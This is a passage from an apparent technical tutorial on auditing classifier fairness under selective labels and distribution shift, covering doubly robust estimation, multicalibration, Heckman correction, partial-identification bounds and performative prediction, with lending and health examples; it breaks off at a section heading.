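ψ = m(x, a) + (Z / ê(x, a)) · (Y − m(x, a)).

For an applicant without a recorded outcome, Z is 0 and ψ is just the prediction. The corrected true positive rate is then a ratio of two totals:

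TPR_a = (sum of ψ over accepted members of group a) / (sum of ψ over all members of group a).

The false positive rate uses 1 − ψ in place of ψ. The bank corrects both totals before dividing because the model's error may differ between accepted people and the whole group.

Individual values of ψ look odd. In the example, a low scorer who repaid gets 0.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 7.75, one who defaulted gets −2.25, and one without a loan gets 0.25. Only their total is meaningful, and here it is 4 × 7.75 − 6 × 2.25 + 90 × 0.25 = 40.

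### Why one correct model is enough

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the outcome model or the inclusion model is right. To see why, let q be the true repayment rate of people with given features and group, and e their true inclusion probability. If outcomes are missing at random, those of them on record repay at the rate q too, so the average ψ is

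m + (e/ê) · (q − m).

Subtracting q leaves the error:

(q − m) · (e/ê − 1).

The first factor is zero if the outcome model is correct, and the second is zero if the inclusion model is correct. So if either model is correct, errors in the other's predictions or weights don't matter. If both models are wrong, the estimate is off by the product of their errors, which is small when both errors are small.

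Suppose the bank estimates the approval rate of group b's low scorers at 8% instead of 10%, so each one on record gets a weight of 12.5.

| Method | Creditworthy low scorers | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 60% |
| Imputation alone | 25 | 71% |
| Weighting alone | 50 | 55% |
| Doubly robust | 43.75 | 58% |

The doubly robust estimate is the closest here, but this isn't guaranteed when both models are wrong. If the bank estimated the approval rate at 3%, the correction would add 50 people instead of 15, and the resulting estimate of 75 would be much further from the truth than the estimate from imputation alone.

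The correction also removes some of the noise in weighting. If the lender happened to approve 15 low scorers instead of 10, and 6 of them repaid, weighting alone would count 60 creditworthy low scorers, even with the correct weight of 10. The doubly robust estimate would be 47.5 with the poor model. With a model that predicts 40%, the residuals would cancel and the estimate would be exactly 40. But luck in who repays is harder to remove. If the lender approved 10 low scorers and 6 of them repaid, both methods would give 60.

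The bank should fit the models on one part of the data and compute the residuals on another. Otherwise, a flexible model can memorise the outcomes of the 10 low scorers on record, and its residuals for these people are then close to zero however badly it predicts the other 90. Splitting the sample lets the bank use flexible machine learning models and still calculate a margin of error. Ulichney and Coston prove this for their estimator of a model's average error, provided that the error of each fitted model shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 10%. Two errors of that size multiply to 1%, about the size of ordinary sampling error.

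### Searching for subgroups with biased predictions

The doubly robust estimate needs inclusion probabilities for one particular target population. Another approach is to improve the predictor until its residuals average out in so many subgroups that little is left to correct. A predictor m is multiaccurate over a collection C of functions if, among labelled people,

|E[c(X, A) · (Y − m(X, A))]| ≤ α for every c in C,

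where α is a small tolerance. A function c can be 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, or it can give people graded weights. Multicalibration is stricter. It also requires the residuals to average out among people with the same prediction, so that within each subgroup about 30% of those with a prediction of 30% repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a fairness requirement, to protect subgroups from systematically wrong predictions.

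The usual algorithm for multiaccuracy alternates between auditing and updating:

1. Start with any predictor and compute its residuals on labelled data.
2. Fit a simple model, such as a ridge regression or a small decision tree, that predicts the residuals from the features. This gives a candidate function c.
3. Compute the average of c times the residual on a separate part of the data. If it exceeds α, add a small multiple of c to the predictions: m ← m + η·c.
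4. Repeat until the search finds no such function.

In the example, the auditor would find that low scorers in group b have a mean residual of 0.15 and raise their prediction from 25% to 40%. This doesn't require knowing that the lender approved only a tenth of them. For multicalibration, the auditor also checks residuals separately for people with low, middling and high predictions.

Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, prove for a broad class of such algorithms that the loop must end. With squared error the argument is short. An update changes the mean squared error by

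−2η · E[c · (Y − m)] + η² · E[c²].

An update happens only when the first average exceeds α. If E[c²] is at most B, setting η = α/B lowers the mean squared error by at least α²/B. The error can't fall below zero, so the number of updates is limited. If the initial prediction is 50% for everyone, the error starts at 0.25. With c between 0 and 1 and α = 0.01, there can then be at most 2,500 updates. The search in step 2 is the hard part, and Deng and colleagues leave it to a separate learning algorithm. If this auditor misses a biased subgroup, the loop stops too early.

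### One predictor for many populations

The weights that make a labelled sample resemble a target population are functions of the features, so an auditor can include them in the collection of functions it tests. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed in *Universal adaptability* that a predictor audited in this way estimates the average outcome in a new population about as well as weighting does, even if that population was unknown during training. Fitting the predictor requires only labelled data from the source, and using it requires only the features of people in the target.

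Let w(x) be the true weight that turns the source into the target, as in the previous section, and let C be a collection of candidate weights. If m is multiaccurate over C and the outcome rate for given features is the same in both populations, then for every c in C,

error of the average prediction ≤ error of the estimate weighted by c + α + E|c(X) − w(X)|,

where the last average is over the source. If C contains the true weights, the last term disappears and so does the error of the weighted estimate, which leaves only α.

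The proof rewrites the error in the target as a weighted average over the source and splits it in two:

E_target[Y − m] = E_source[w · (Y − m)] = E_source[c · (Y − m)] + E_source[(w − c) · (Y − m)].

By multiaccuracy, the first part is at most α in absolute value. In the second part, Y and m both lie between 0 and 1, so the residual is at most 1 in absolute value and the second part is at most E|w − c|. The error is therefore at most α + E|w − c|. The theorem's bound is looser because it also includes the error of the weighted estimate, which can't be negative.

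Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys linked to death records, using a source of 20,050 adults to estimate how many of the 19,738 adults in the target died within 15 years. The share of people aged 75 or over was twice as high in the source as in the target, so average mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the source, then updated it with a ridge regression as the auditor. They compared this method with two versions of weighting, one that used a single set of weights for everyone and one that estimated new weights for each subgroup.

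| People in the target survey | Actual mortality (%) | Error of source average | Error of weighting | Error of weighting by subgroup | Error of random forest | Error after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
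| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 or over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The updates made the random forest more accurate in 11 of the 12 subgroups that Kim and colleagues examined, and the updated forest was more accurate than the single set of weights in 9. It was still inaccurate for the youngest adults, estimating their mortality at 4%, nearly twice the actual figure. A forest trained on reweighted data had a slightly smaller error for the population as a whole, 0.35 percentage points, but it had to be trained for this particular target.

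A second experiment used 31,319 interviews from online opt-in surveys to estimate turnout in the 2014 midterm election, and exaggerated the difference between source and target by increasing amounts. Weighting stayed nearly unbiased but became very noisy. Trimming the weights reduced the noise but added error under extreme shifts. The plain random forest became steadily more biased. With a ridge regression as auditor, the updated forest had low error throughout. With a decision tree as auditor, the updated forest did well when a tree had also generated the shift and badly when a logistic model had, as expected from the theorem's last term.

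Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, extend the idea to predicting how much a treatment would help a given person. Their updates can correct either ordinary predictions or a model fitted to doubly robust values like ψ. The updated predictions performed well when the population changed in unknown ways, but more specialised methods make better use of the data when the population stays the same. In one setting, they fit a predictor to a large observational study with unreliable treatment comparisons and audit it on a small randomised trial. A bank that lent to a few hundred randomly chosen applicants could correct a model of its ordinary borrowers in the same way.

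### From average outcomes to error rates

The theorem of Kim and colleagues concerns average outcomes, such as the share of a group that would repay. Accurate averages are not enough for equal opportunity, because a predictor can get a group's total number of creditworthy people right while overestimating how many are among the accepted and underestimating how many are among the rejected.

In the example, an audit can leave this error in place. Suppose the auditor checks only one function for group b, which assigns the correct weights of 10, 2 and 1 to low, middle and high scorers. It finds that the weighted residuals add up to 15 and updates the predictions in proportion to the weights until the sum is zero.

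| Audited functions for group b | Low | Middle | High | Total creditworthy | Estimated true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 30 | 30 | 85 | 70.6% |
| Weights over the whole group | 37.9 | 31.6 | 30.5 | 100 | 62.1% |
| Weights over the whole group and over accepted people | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 60.0% |

The first update gives the correct total, as the theorem guarantees, but it also raises predictions for middle and high scorers, which were already correct. The estimated true positive rate is still 2.1 points too high. Auditing accepted people separately removes this error.

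The general requirement follows from writing the true positive rate as a ratio of two averages over the target population:

TPR_a = E[1{A = a} · Ŷ · Y] / E[1{A = a} · Y].

Replacing Y with the prediction m changes the numerator by the average of 1{A = a} · Ŷ · (Y − m) over the target, which equals the average of w · 1{A = a} · Ŷ · (Y − m) over the labelled sample. The denominator changes by the same expression without Ŷ. For each group, the collection must therefore contain w · 1{A = a} and w · 1{A = a} · Ŷ, or close approximations to them, so the auditor has to check the reweighted group as a whole and the part of it that the classifier accepts. False positive rates need no further functions, because the residual of 1 − Y is the residual of Y with the sign reversed.

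Ye and Li (2026) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Multicalibration Boosting*. If a predictor passes the audit in the source for every product of a candidate weight and a subgroup function, it also passes in the target for the subgroup functions alone. The tolerance in the target grows with the distance between the true weights and the nearest candidate. The result needed for equal opportunity and equalized odds follows when the subgroup functions are the acceptance regions within each group.

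The tolerance has to be small compared with the fraction of the population who are creditworthy members of the group. Suppose the audit guarantees that both averages are within 0.01 of their population values. If the group's creditworthy members make up 20% of the population, the estimated true positive rate could be off by up to 2/19, or about 11 points. If they make up 5%, it could be off by up to 50 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

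A bank that is still choosing its thresholds has to audit the acceptance region of every threshold it might use. When the predictor serves as the score, these regions also change whenever the predictor is updated. Multicalibration within groups deals with both problems. If the weighted residuals average to zero at each prediction level, they also average to zero above any threshold, because everyone above a threshold belongs to one of the levels above it.

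None of these guarantees covers concept shift. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, address it by letting the audited functions depend on the outcome as well as the features. Their weaker guarantee is that, in each target population covered by the collection of audited functions, relabelling the predictions, for example changing every 30% to 40%, could not reduce the squared error by much. If the collection is too rich, the guarantee becomes impossible to achieve, because auditing with c = Y would require the predictor to know every outcome in advance.

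### What the auditor can find

Ye and Li also work out which subgroups the final predictor is accurate for. Each update adds a function to the predictor, so its accuracy extends to any subgroup that a sum of audited functions can describe or approximate. This adds little when the auditor uses a fixed list of groups. For example, checking women and Black applicants separately does not check Black women. Small decision trees add much more, because sums of many trees can approximate complicated subgroups that no single tree describes.

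They prove that the usual stopping rule is sound as long as the search always finds a function that is at least a fixed fraction as bad as the worst one. For squared error, they also show that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/α², whereas earlier bounds grew with 1/α² itself.

Their simulations illustrate why an accurate predictor may still need an audit. The outcome depended on five continuous features and two binary ones, which stood for gender and ethnicity. A random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but more bias within the four demographic groups. They then updated both predictors with three kinds of auditor:

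- A constant auditor, which can only shift all predictions in a given range up or down, helped little unless it treated the four groups separately.
- Linear and tree-based auditors reduced both bias and prediction error much more.
- When neither the auditor's features nor its partition of the data revealed gender and ethnicity, no auditor reduced the groups' average bias noticeably.

So a bank can't expect an audit to repair group differences if the bank withholds group membership and nothing else in the data serves as a proxy for it. Tree-based auditors brought much larger gains than the other two under simulated covariate shifts towards irregularly shaped subgroups. Ye and Li recommend building likely shifts into the auditor if they are known, and using trees otherwise.

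Ordinary boosting, which only minimises overall error, reached a lower error than multicalibration, and running too many rounds of updates overfitted the data. Choosing the number of rounds by cross-validation worked well in most settings.

### Selective tests and a new hospital

The doubly robust correction can also handle two differences at once, as in the problem that Ulichney and Coston study, where a model moves to a new hospital and the old one tested only some of its patients. Let L be the model's loss on a patient, meaning the size of its prediction error, and let m(x) now be the predicted loss for a patient with features x. Their estimate is

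average of m(x) over the new hospital's patients + average of Z · w(x) · (L − m(x)) over the old hospital's patients,

where Z = 1 marks a tested patient and w(x) is the two-part weight from the previous section, which corrects for the change of hospital and for selective testing. The estimate is right on average if the loss model is right. Otherwise both parts of the weight have to be right.

For their intensive-care experiments, Ulichney and Coston trained a model at a hospital with typical patients and estimated its error there and at three others, one with younger patients and more African Americans, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. In the experiment with simulated outcomes, they also simulated the testing but kept the patients' real features. Older patients had a higher risk, and doctors tested them less often as selection grew stronger, while the overall share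 of tested patients stayed about the same.

A method that corrected only for differences between hospitals overstated the model's error at every hospital, and by more as selection grew stronger. A method that corrected only for selective testing was accurate at the original hospital but biased at the other three. The combined estimator had the least bias at those three, but its advantage was less clear when the comparison also included random error. One of the simpler methods did about as well at two of them, and the margins of error at the third were too wide to tell which method was best.

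The experiment with real laboratory results covered outcomes such as low blood oxygen and a raised level of BNP, a marker of heart strain. The model's true error was unknown, but for BNP at two hospitals and low blood oxygen at one, correcting only for selective testing gave a significantly lower estimate of that error than the combined method did. A hospital that relied on the simpler correction might have overestimated how well the model would work.

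These experiments measure average error, not fairness, though Ulichney and Coston suggest applying the method to subgroups. A true positive rate would require two estimates per group. The first would replace L with an indicator for patients who have the disease and whom the model flags, and the second would replace L with an indicator for all patients with the disease. Dividing the first by the second estimates the group's true positive rate at the new hospital.

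They also used simulated data to test what happens when the assumptions fail. The combined estimator stayed unbiased when some kinds of patient became very unlikely to be tested. But when an unrecorded variable affected both who got tested and who was ill, every method became more biased as the variable's influence grew.

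## When selection depended on information missing from the data

Weighting and residual corrections both give wrong estimates if past decision-makers acted on unrecorded signs of the outcome, because outcomes are then not missing at random. In an earlier example, 40 of group b's 100 low scorers would repay, and loan officers used interviews to pick 10 borrowers, 8 of whom would repay. Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts a 40% chance of repayment for low scorers. The mean residual is zero across all 100 applicants, but 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 among the 10 borrowers. A doubly robust estimate therefore adds 100 × 0.4 = 40 repayers to the model's correct count of 40, giving 80. An audit for multiaccuracy raises the prediction to 80% and stops, because the borrowers' residuals then average zero, although only 32 of the 90 rejected applicants (36%) would repay.

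Applicants also make choices for unrecorded reasons. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) studies a bank that learns an applicant's outcome only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. That acceptance may depend on offers from competitors. Suppose the bank approves 20 low scorers at random, 8 of whom would repay. If 4 of those 8 take a cheaper loan elsewhere and the other 16 applicants accept, only 25% of the borrowers repay, and the bank underestimates how often low scorers would repay. Interviews and competing offers can push the error in opposite directions, so the bank may not know whether its records overstate or understate repayment.

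### Heckman's correction

One response is to model the hidden selection. The economist James Heckman developed the standard method in the 1970s for numerical outcomes, such as the amount a borrower repays. It has two equations:

selection: a person enters the labelled sample if x₁γ + u > 0

outcome: Y = x₂β + ε

Here x₁ and x₂ are the recorded features in each equation, and γ and β are their coefficients. The error u stands for everything unrecorded that affected selection, and ε for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome. Heckman assumed that both errors are normal, u with standard deviation 1 and ε with standard deviation σ, and that their correlation is ρ. If loan officers can spot good borrowers in interviews, ρ is positive.

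The correlation implies that people with a given u have an average outcome error of

E[ε | u] = ρσ · u.

Among labelled people, u exceeds −c, where c = x₁γ. The average of a standard normal variable above −c is φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. (The integral of u·φ(u) from −c upwards is φ(c), and the chance of being above −c is Φ(c).) Combining the two results gives

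E[Y | features, labelled] = x₂β + ρσ · λ(c), with λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c).

The term λ is the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero for people who were almost certain to enter the sample and large for people who were unlikely to.

Heckman's procedure first fits a probit model to everyone, labelled or not, to predict selection from their features. This gives an estimate of λ for each person. The procedure then runs a linear regression on the labelled people, with λ as an additional feature. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β, which describes the whole population.

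Suppose ρσ is 0.5 and outcomes have the same average in two groups. If the bank approves half of group a, λ is about 0.80, so its borrowers' average outcome is 0.40 above the group's average. If it approves a tenth of group b, λ is about 1.75 and the gap is 0.88. Unequal screening alone therefore makes group b's borrowers look better than group a's by 0.48. The same mechanism produces Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal.

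### Fair regression with a selection correction

Du, Wu and Tong (2021), in *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, combined Heckman's correction with fairness constraints. One constraint requires the average prediction to be the same in both groups, which is the regression counterpart of demographic parity. Another requires equal mean squared errors. For the first, they derive a closed formula. Let X be the matrix of labelled people's features, including λ, let y be their outcomes, and let d be the difference between the two groups' average features. The fair coefficients are

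(XᵀX)⁻¹ · (Xᵀy − μd), where μ = dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy / dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d.

Du and colleagues call the corrected constraint unbiased, but they compute d from the labelled sample only, and it includes λ. Write θ for the coefficient on λ, and use bars for averages among labelled people. The constraint is then

x̄_a·β + θ·λ̄_a = x̄_b·β + θ·λ̄_b, or x̄_a·β − x̄_b·β = θ · (λ̄_b − λ̄_a).

With θ = 0.5 and the screening rates above, the right-hand side is 0.48, so the constraint forces x₂β, the part of the prediction that describes the population, to be 0.48 higher on average for group a's borrowers than for group b's. If borrowers and applicants had the same average features, predictions from x₂β would disadvantage group b by 0.48 among all applicants. Adding λ to new applicants' predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the sum predicts how they would do if the old screen had selected them. The new applicants'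 average features and λ also usually differ from the borrowers'.

A bank that has kept its rejected applications can avoid this by computing d from the average features of all applicants and setting λ to zero in the same formula. The average of x₂β is then equal across groups among all applicants on file. The constraint on squared errors is harder to repair because it depends on outcomes, which the bank has only for borrowers. In the example with σ = 1, selection lowers the variance of the errors from 1 to 0.84 in group a and 0.79 in group b, so equal squared errors among borrowers wouldn't mean equal squared errors among applicants.

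The method did better in experiments than one might expect from this analysis. Du and colleagues predicted crime rates in 1,994 American communities, the grades of 2,700 law students and the risk scores of 4,397 criminal defendants. In each case they hid about 30% of the training outcomes and tested on separate data. In one comparison, Heckman's correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.0923 to 0.0553. In another, adding the correction to a fair regression reduced the gap between the groups' squared errors from 0.0612 to 0.0162. On the crime data, the uncorrected version got worse as the share of hidden outcomes rose from 10% to 40%, while the corrected version stayed stable.

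These tests were fairly easy. Du and colleagues decided which outcomes to hide by splitting each data set on a recorded variable, such as a community's poverty rate or a student's year of birth, so no decision-maker with private information chose the sample. The close match between fairness in the labelled sample and in the test data is encouraging, but the constraint doesn't guarantee such a match.

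### Normal errors and a variable that affects only selection

The size of Heckman's correction depends on the assumption that the unrecorded factor u is normally distributed. Suppose u is instead uniformly distributed, with the same variance and the same link to outcomes. Approving half of group a and a tenth of group b then creates a gap of 0.35, compared with 0.48 under a normal distribution, so a bank that assumes normality corrects too much. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to this assumption.

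The method also needs a variable that affects selection but not outcomes. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization*, call it an instrument for selection. Without one, λ depends only on the features that predict the outcome, often almost linearly, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from theirs. In surveys, the interviewer's gender or how researchers contacted people might serve as an instrument.

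In lending, the instrument could be the loan officer who happened to handle the application. Suppose one officer approves half of a certain kind of applicant and another approves a tenth. The officers' λ values then differ by about 0.96. If the second officer's borrowers do better by 0.48, ρσ must be about 0.48/0.96 = 0.5. This inference fails if the second officer's applicants were better to begin with. The data can show that an instrument affects selection, but not that it is unrelated to the outcome. Gkatzionis and colleagues found that the estimates can have large standard errors even with a valid instrument.

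Repayment is usually a yes-or-no outcome, whereas Heckman's second step is a linear regression. Simply adding λ to a logistic regression isn't justified, because the derivation above relies on the error being added to the outcome itself. One alternative is to assume that a person repays if x₂β + ε > 0, with the same correlated normal errors. The repayment rate among borrowers is then

P(ε > −x₂β and u > −x₁γ) / P(u > −x₁γ),

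and the bank can choose the β, γ and ρ that best fit its records. Gkatzionis and colleagues also describe a method by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth that works with logistic regression. It replaces normality with the assumption that the instrument doesn't affect how much labelled and unlabelled people with the same features differ. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) takes a machine learning approach, in which separate classifiers predict the missing labels and estimate a selection value for the people concerned before the final classifier is trained.

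If one of these methods gives a repayment probability for every applicant, the bank can estimate the true positive rate the same way it does with imputation.

### Bounds on the true positive rate

A bank that doesn't trust any model of the selection can still work out the range of true positive rates consistent with its records. Suppose 60 of group b's 100 borrowers repaid, and the new classifier accepts 45 of those 60, or 75%. It also accepts 20 of the group's 100 unlabelled applicants. At worst, none of those 20 would repay and all of the other 80 would, which gives a rate of 45/(60 + 80), or 32%. At best, all 20 would repay and none of the other 80 would, which gives 65/80, or 81%.

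If group a has the same counts, the two groups' true positive rates are equal in the labelled sample but could differ by up to 49 percentage points in the population, in either direction.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated such calculations for an auditor who sees only people's groups, outcomes and predicted outcomes, not their features. In this form of sensitivity analysis, the auditor draws a causal graph of how the bias arose and sets a limit on its severity, such as the maximum share of the population missing from the sample. A solver then finds the largest and smallest gaps between groups that are consistent with the data, the graph and the limit. Raising the limit step by step shows how much bias would make a fairness result meaningless.

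Fawkes and colleagues applied the method to 14 standard fairness data sets, using three types of classifier trained to satisfy various criteria. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion. Equalized odds was less robust than equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates alone, because they measured it by the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity, which requires accepted people to have the same repayment rate in each group, was the most fragile. When they allowed up to 5% of the population to be missing from the Adult census data and up to 5% of labels to be wrong, the upper bound on the equalized odds gap reached the largest value possible.

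If a group's creditworthy members make up 4% of the population, errors in 5% of the labels could affect every one of them. These gaps are worst cases, which Fawkes and colleagues don't suggest are likely. They conclude that an auditor needs further assumptions to learn much, and advise starting with as few as possible to see which ones the result depends on.

Selective labels leave more information than the paper's main setting, where nothing is known about the missing people. In the example, the range would be 28% to 91% if the bank didn't know which of the 100 unlabelled applicants the classifier accepts. Because the bank has their features on file, it can run the classifier on them, which narrows the range to 32% to 81% and lets it calculate demographic parity exactly.

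### Limiting how different the rejected can be

The worst case in the example is far-fetched, since it requires everyone the classifier accepts among the unlabelled to default and everyone it rejects to repay. Rambachan and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the difference between unlabelled and labelled people with the same features:

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, unlabelled) − P(Y = 1 | x, labelled).

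If δ is zero everywhere, outcomes are missing at random. If it can take any value, the result is the widest range.

To apply this to the example, suppose the classifier accepts 50 of the 100 borrowers, and 45 of those 50 repaid. It rejects the other 50, of whom 15 repaid. For simplicity, assume that everyone it accepts has the same features, and likewise everyone it rejects. The repayment rates among borrowers are 90% for those it accepts and 30% for those it rejects.

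| Largest allowed difference in repayment rates | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points (missing at random) | 62% |
| 10 points | 56% to 68% |
| 20 points | 52% to 74% |
| 30 points | 48% to 81% |
| No limit | 32% to 81% |

An analyst can also calculate how much unlabelled applicants would have to differ from borrowers with the same features to overturn a conclusion. If group a's true positive rate is known to be 70%, the gap between the groups appears to be 8 points when outcomes are missing at random. The gap could be zero if the difference between unlabelled applicants and borrowers in group b were about 14 points. Whether a difference that large is believable depends on what loan officers could see and why applicants went elsewhere.

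Rambachan and colleagues applied this approach to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019, about a third of which led to a loan. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at most a set number of times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. A credit score trained on funded applicants had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with higher incomes. The ranges of possible error for the two groups began to overlap only when this limit reached 1.69. The score ranked applicants by risk almost equally well in both groups to begin with, and the ranges for that measure already overlapped at a limit of 1.25.

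In these analyses, Rambachan and colleagues assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. This assumption fits a bank that screens out bad risks, but not the competing offers they also mention. If the safest applicants often borrowed elsewhere, unfunded applicants could be less likely to default, and the ranges would have to extend in the other direction too.

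The limits can also come from other data. A rejected mortgage applicant may have a credit card, and the bank may know whether they paid it off. If card payments are as informative about mortgage repayment for rejected applicants as for borrowers, the card data limit how far the two groups' mortgage repayment rates can differ.

### Strict and lenient decision-makers

A rejected applicant might have received a loan from a different officer. If applications go to officers at random, every officer sees the same mix of applicants, and the bank can combine what it learns from each officer. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out how much the bank can learn this way.

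Take applicants with the same recorded features. Officer A approves 70% of them, and 54% of all A's applicants receive a loan and repay it. The repayment rate among all such applicants must then be at least 54%, and at most 84%, in case the 30% whom A rejected would all repay. Officer B approves 75%, but only 45% of B's applicants receive a loan and repay, so B's records allow 45% to 70%. Both ranges describe the same population, so the true rate must lie between 54% and 70%. In general, for features x and officers z,

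largest over z of P(approved and repaid | x, z) ≤ P(Y = 1 | x) ≤ smallest over z of [P(approved and repaid | x, z) + P(rejected | x, z)].

Chen and colleagues prove that this range can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

A stronger condition makes it possible to calculate the exact repayment rate for all applicants. Suppose a strict officer approves 40% of applicants, and 28% of applicants receive loans and repay. For a lenient officer, the figures are 80% and 52%. The lenient officer approves an extra 40% of applicants, and an extra 24% receive loans and repay, a rate of 24/40 = 60%. This is the rate for all applicants if the officer's effect on a person's chance of approval is uncorrelated with the unrecorded part of that person's chance of repaying. Chen and colleagues think this condition may often be too strong in practice. It clearly fails for officers A and B, for whom the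 same calculation gives an impossible rate of (54 − 45)/(70 − 75) = −180%.

They then trained classifiers to minimise the worst-case error within the ranges. With two possible outcomes, this means predicting repayment when the midpoint of an applicant's range is above 50%. They tested the method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some of the outcomes by simulating ten officers whose decisions depended on an unrecorded variable. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. The worst-case method was more accurate than both, and its advantage grew with the influence of the unrecorded variable. It was also more accurate than the exact method, even when the exact method's condition held, perhaps because that method divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. Valdrighi and colleagues later adapted the idea to repeated retraining.

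Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same ranges also limit the true positive rate. In the earlier example, the classifier accepts 70 of group b's 200 applicants and rejects 130. Suppose comparing officers shows that between 80% and 90% of those accepted and between 25% and 45% of those rejected would repay. The true positive rate is then between 56/(56 + 58.5), or 49%, and 63/(63 + 32.5), or 66%. Without the comparison, the range was 32% to 81%.

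Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used New York bail judges to get a single estimate instead of a range. They extrapolated from the differences between actual judges to estimate the misconduct rate of all defendants if a judge released everyone. They estimated that an algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. This gap accounted for 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations. The corrected models in their later study, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, were also more accurate.

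All these methods assume that the decision-maker affects only whether the outcome is observed, not the outcome itself. That is doubtful if loan officers also set interest rates, since a higher rate can make default more likely. The problem is sometimes visible in the data, when one officer's lower limit exceeds another's upper limit. Even if the ranges overlap, the assumption may be wrong.

### Outcomes from before the decisions began

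Sometimes records exist from before anyone made the decisions in question. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, used such records to audit how doctors allocate a new treatment. They wanted to know what share of the patients who would die without the treatment receive it, and whether that share differs between groups. Doctors may choose patients for unrecorded reasons, and nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without treatment. But data from before the treatment existed show how many patients with given features die without it.

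Suppose these data imply that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived without treatment, so doctors treat between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients who need it. That is between 44% and 56% of them, however the doctors chose whom to treat.

Recorded features matter more when fewer patients are at risk. If 30 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 30, the share of patients in need who are treated could be anything from 0% to 100%. Recording age can narrow this range. If 27 of the 30 older patients would die untreated and doctors treat 27 of the 30, at least 24 of those treated must be in need, because only three older patients would survive untreated. If 3 of the 70 younger patients would also die untreated and doctors treat 3 of the 70, the overall share is at least 24/30, or 80%. The method assumes that patients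 with the same recorded features have the same risk of dying untreated before and after the treatment becomes available.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, and found racial inequity in who received it. They tested this finding by limiting how strong they assumed unrecorded influences could be. Unrecorded influences as strong as those of important recorded features could not fully explain the inequity.

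## When decisions change outcomes and people

Most of the corrections described so far assume that past decisions hid outcomes without changing them. But even a classifier that is fair on a complete record of everyone's outcomes can become unfair in use, because people act on its predictions and their actions change outcomes. Sometimes the predictions are made in order to change outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. If the help works, many of the predictions turn out to be wrong.

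### How a new decision rule changes outcome rates

In earlier sections, the classifier's prediction was usually also the decision. Suppose instead that a lender sees a prediction Ŷ and then makes its own decision D, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for no loan. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y⁰ without the loan and Y¹ with it, and only one of them occurs.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, used potential outcomes to show how a classifier can lose its fairness even if the applicants stay exactly the same. Among people with the same features and group, let μ⁰ and μ¹ be the shares who would have the favourable outcome without and with a loan. If the lender approves a share d of these people, and nothing unrecorded influences both its choice and the outcome, then

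outcome rate = (1 − d) · μ⁰ + d · μ¹.

When the approval rate changes from d to d′, the outcome rate changes by (d′ − d) · (μ¹ − μ⁰). People with the same features now have a different outcome rate, which is concept shift. If the lender also uses unrecorded information, the formula holds among people who share both the same features and the same unrecorded information, and the overall rate is an average over these groups.

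When decisions change outcomes, any fairness criterion that involves outcomes can fail. The share of positive predictions that come true is the rate of positive outcomes among people with Ŷ = 1, so it changes when the lender treats those people differently. A group's true positive rate changes if the new decisions raise outcomes proportionally more among people with positive predictions than among the rest. Fairness can still hold if the changes in the two groups match.

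Mishler and Dalmasso assume that each group's features and people's potential outcomes stay the same. Demographic parity still holds because it depends only on the first assumption. It fails if loans change the features of the people who apply next time. The parity also applies only to predictions, so a lender with discretion can still approve the two groups at very different rates.

### The homeownership example

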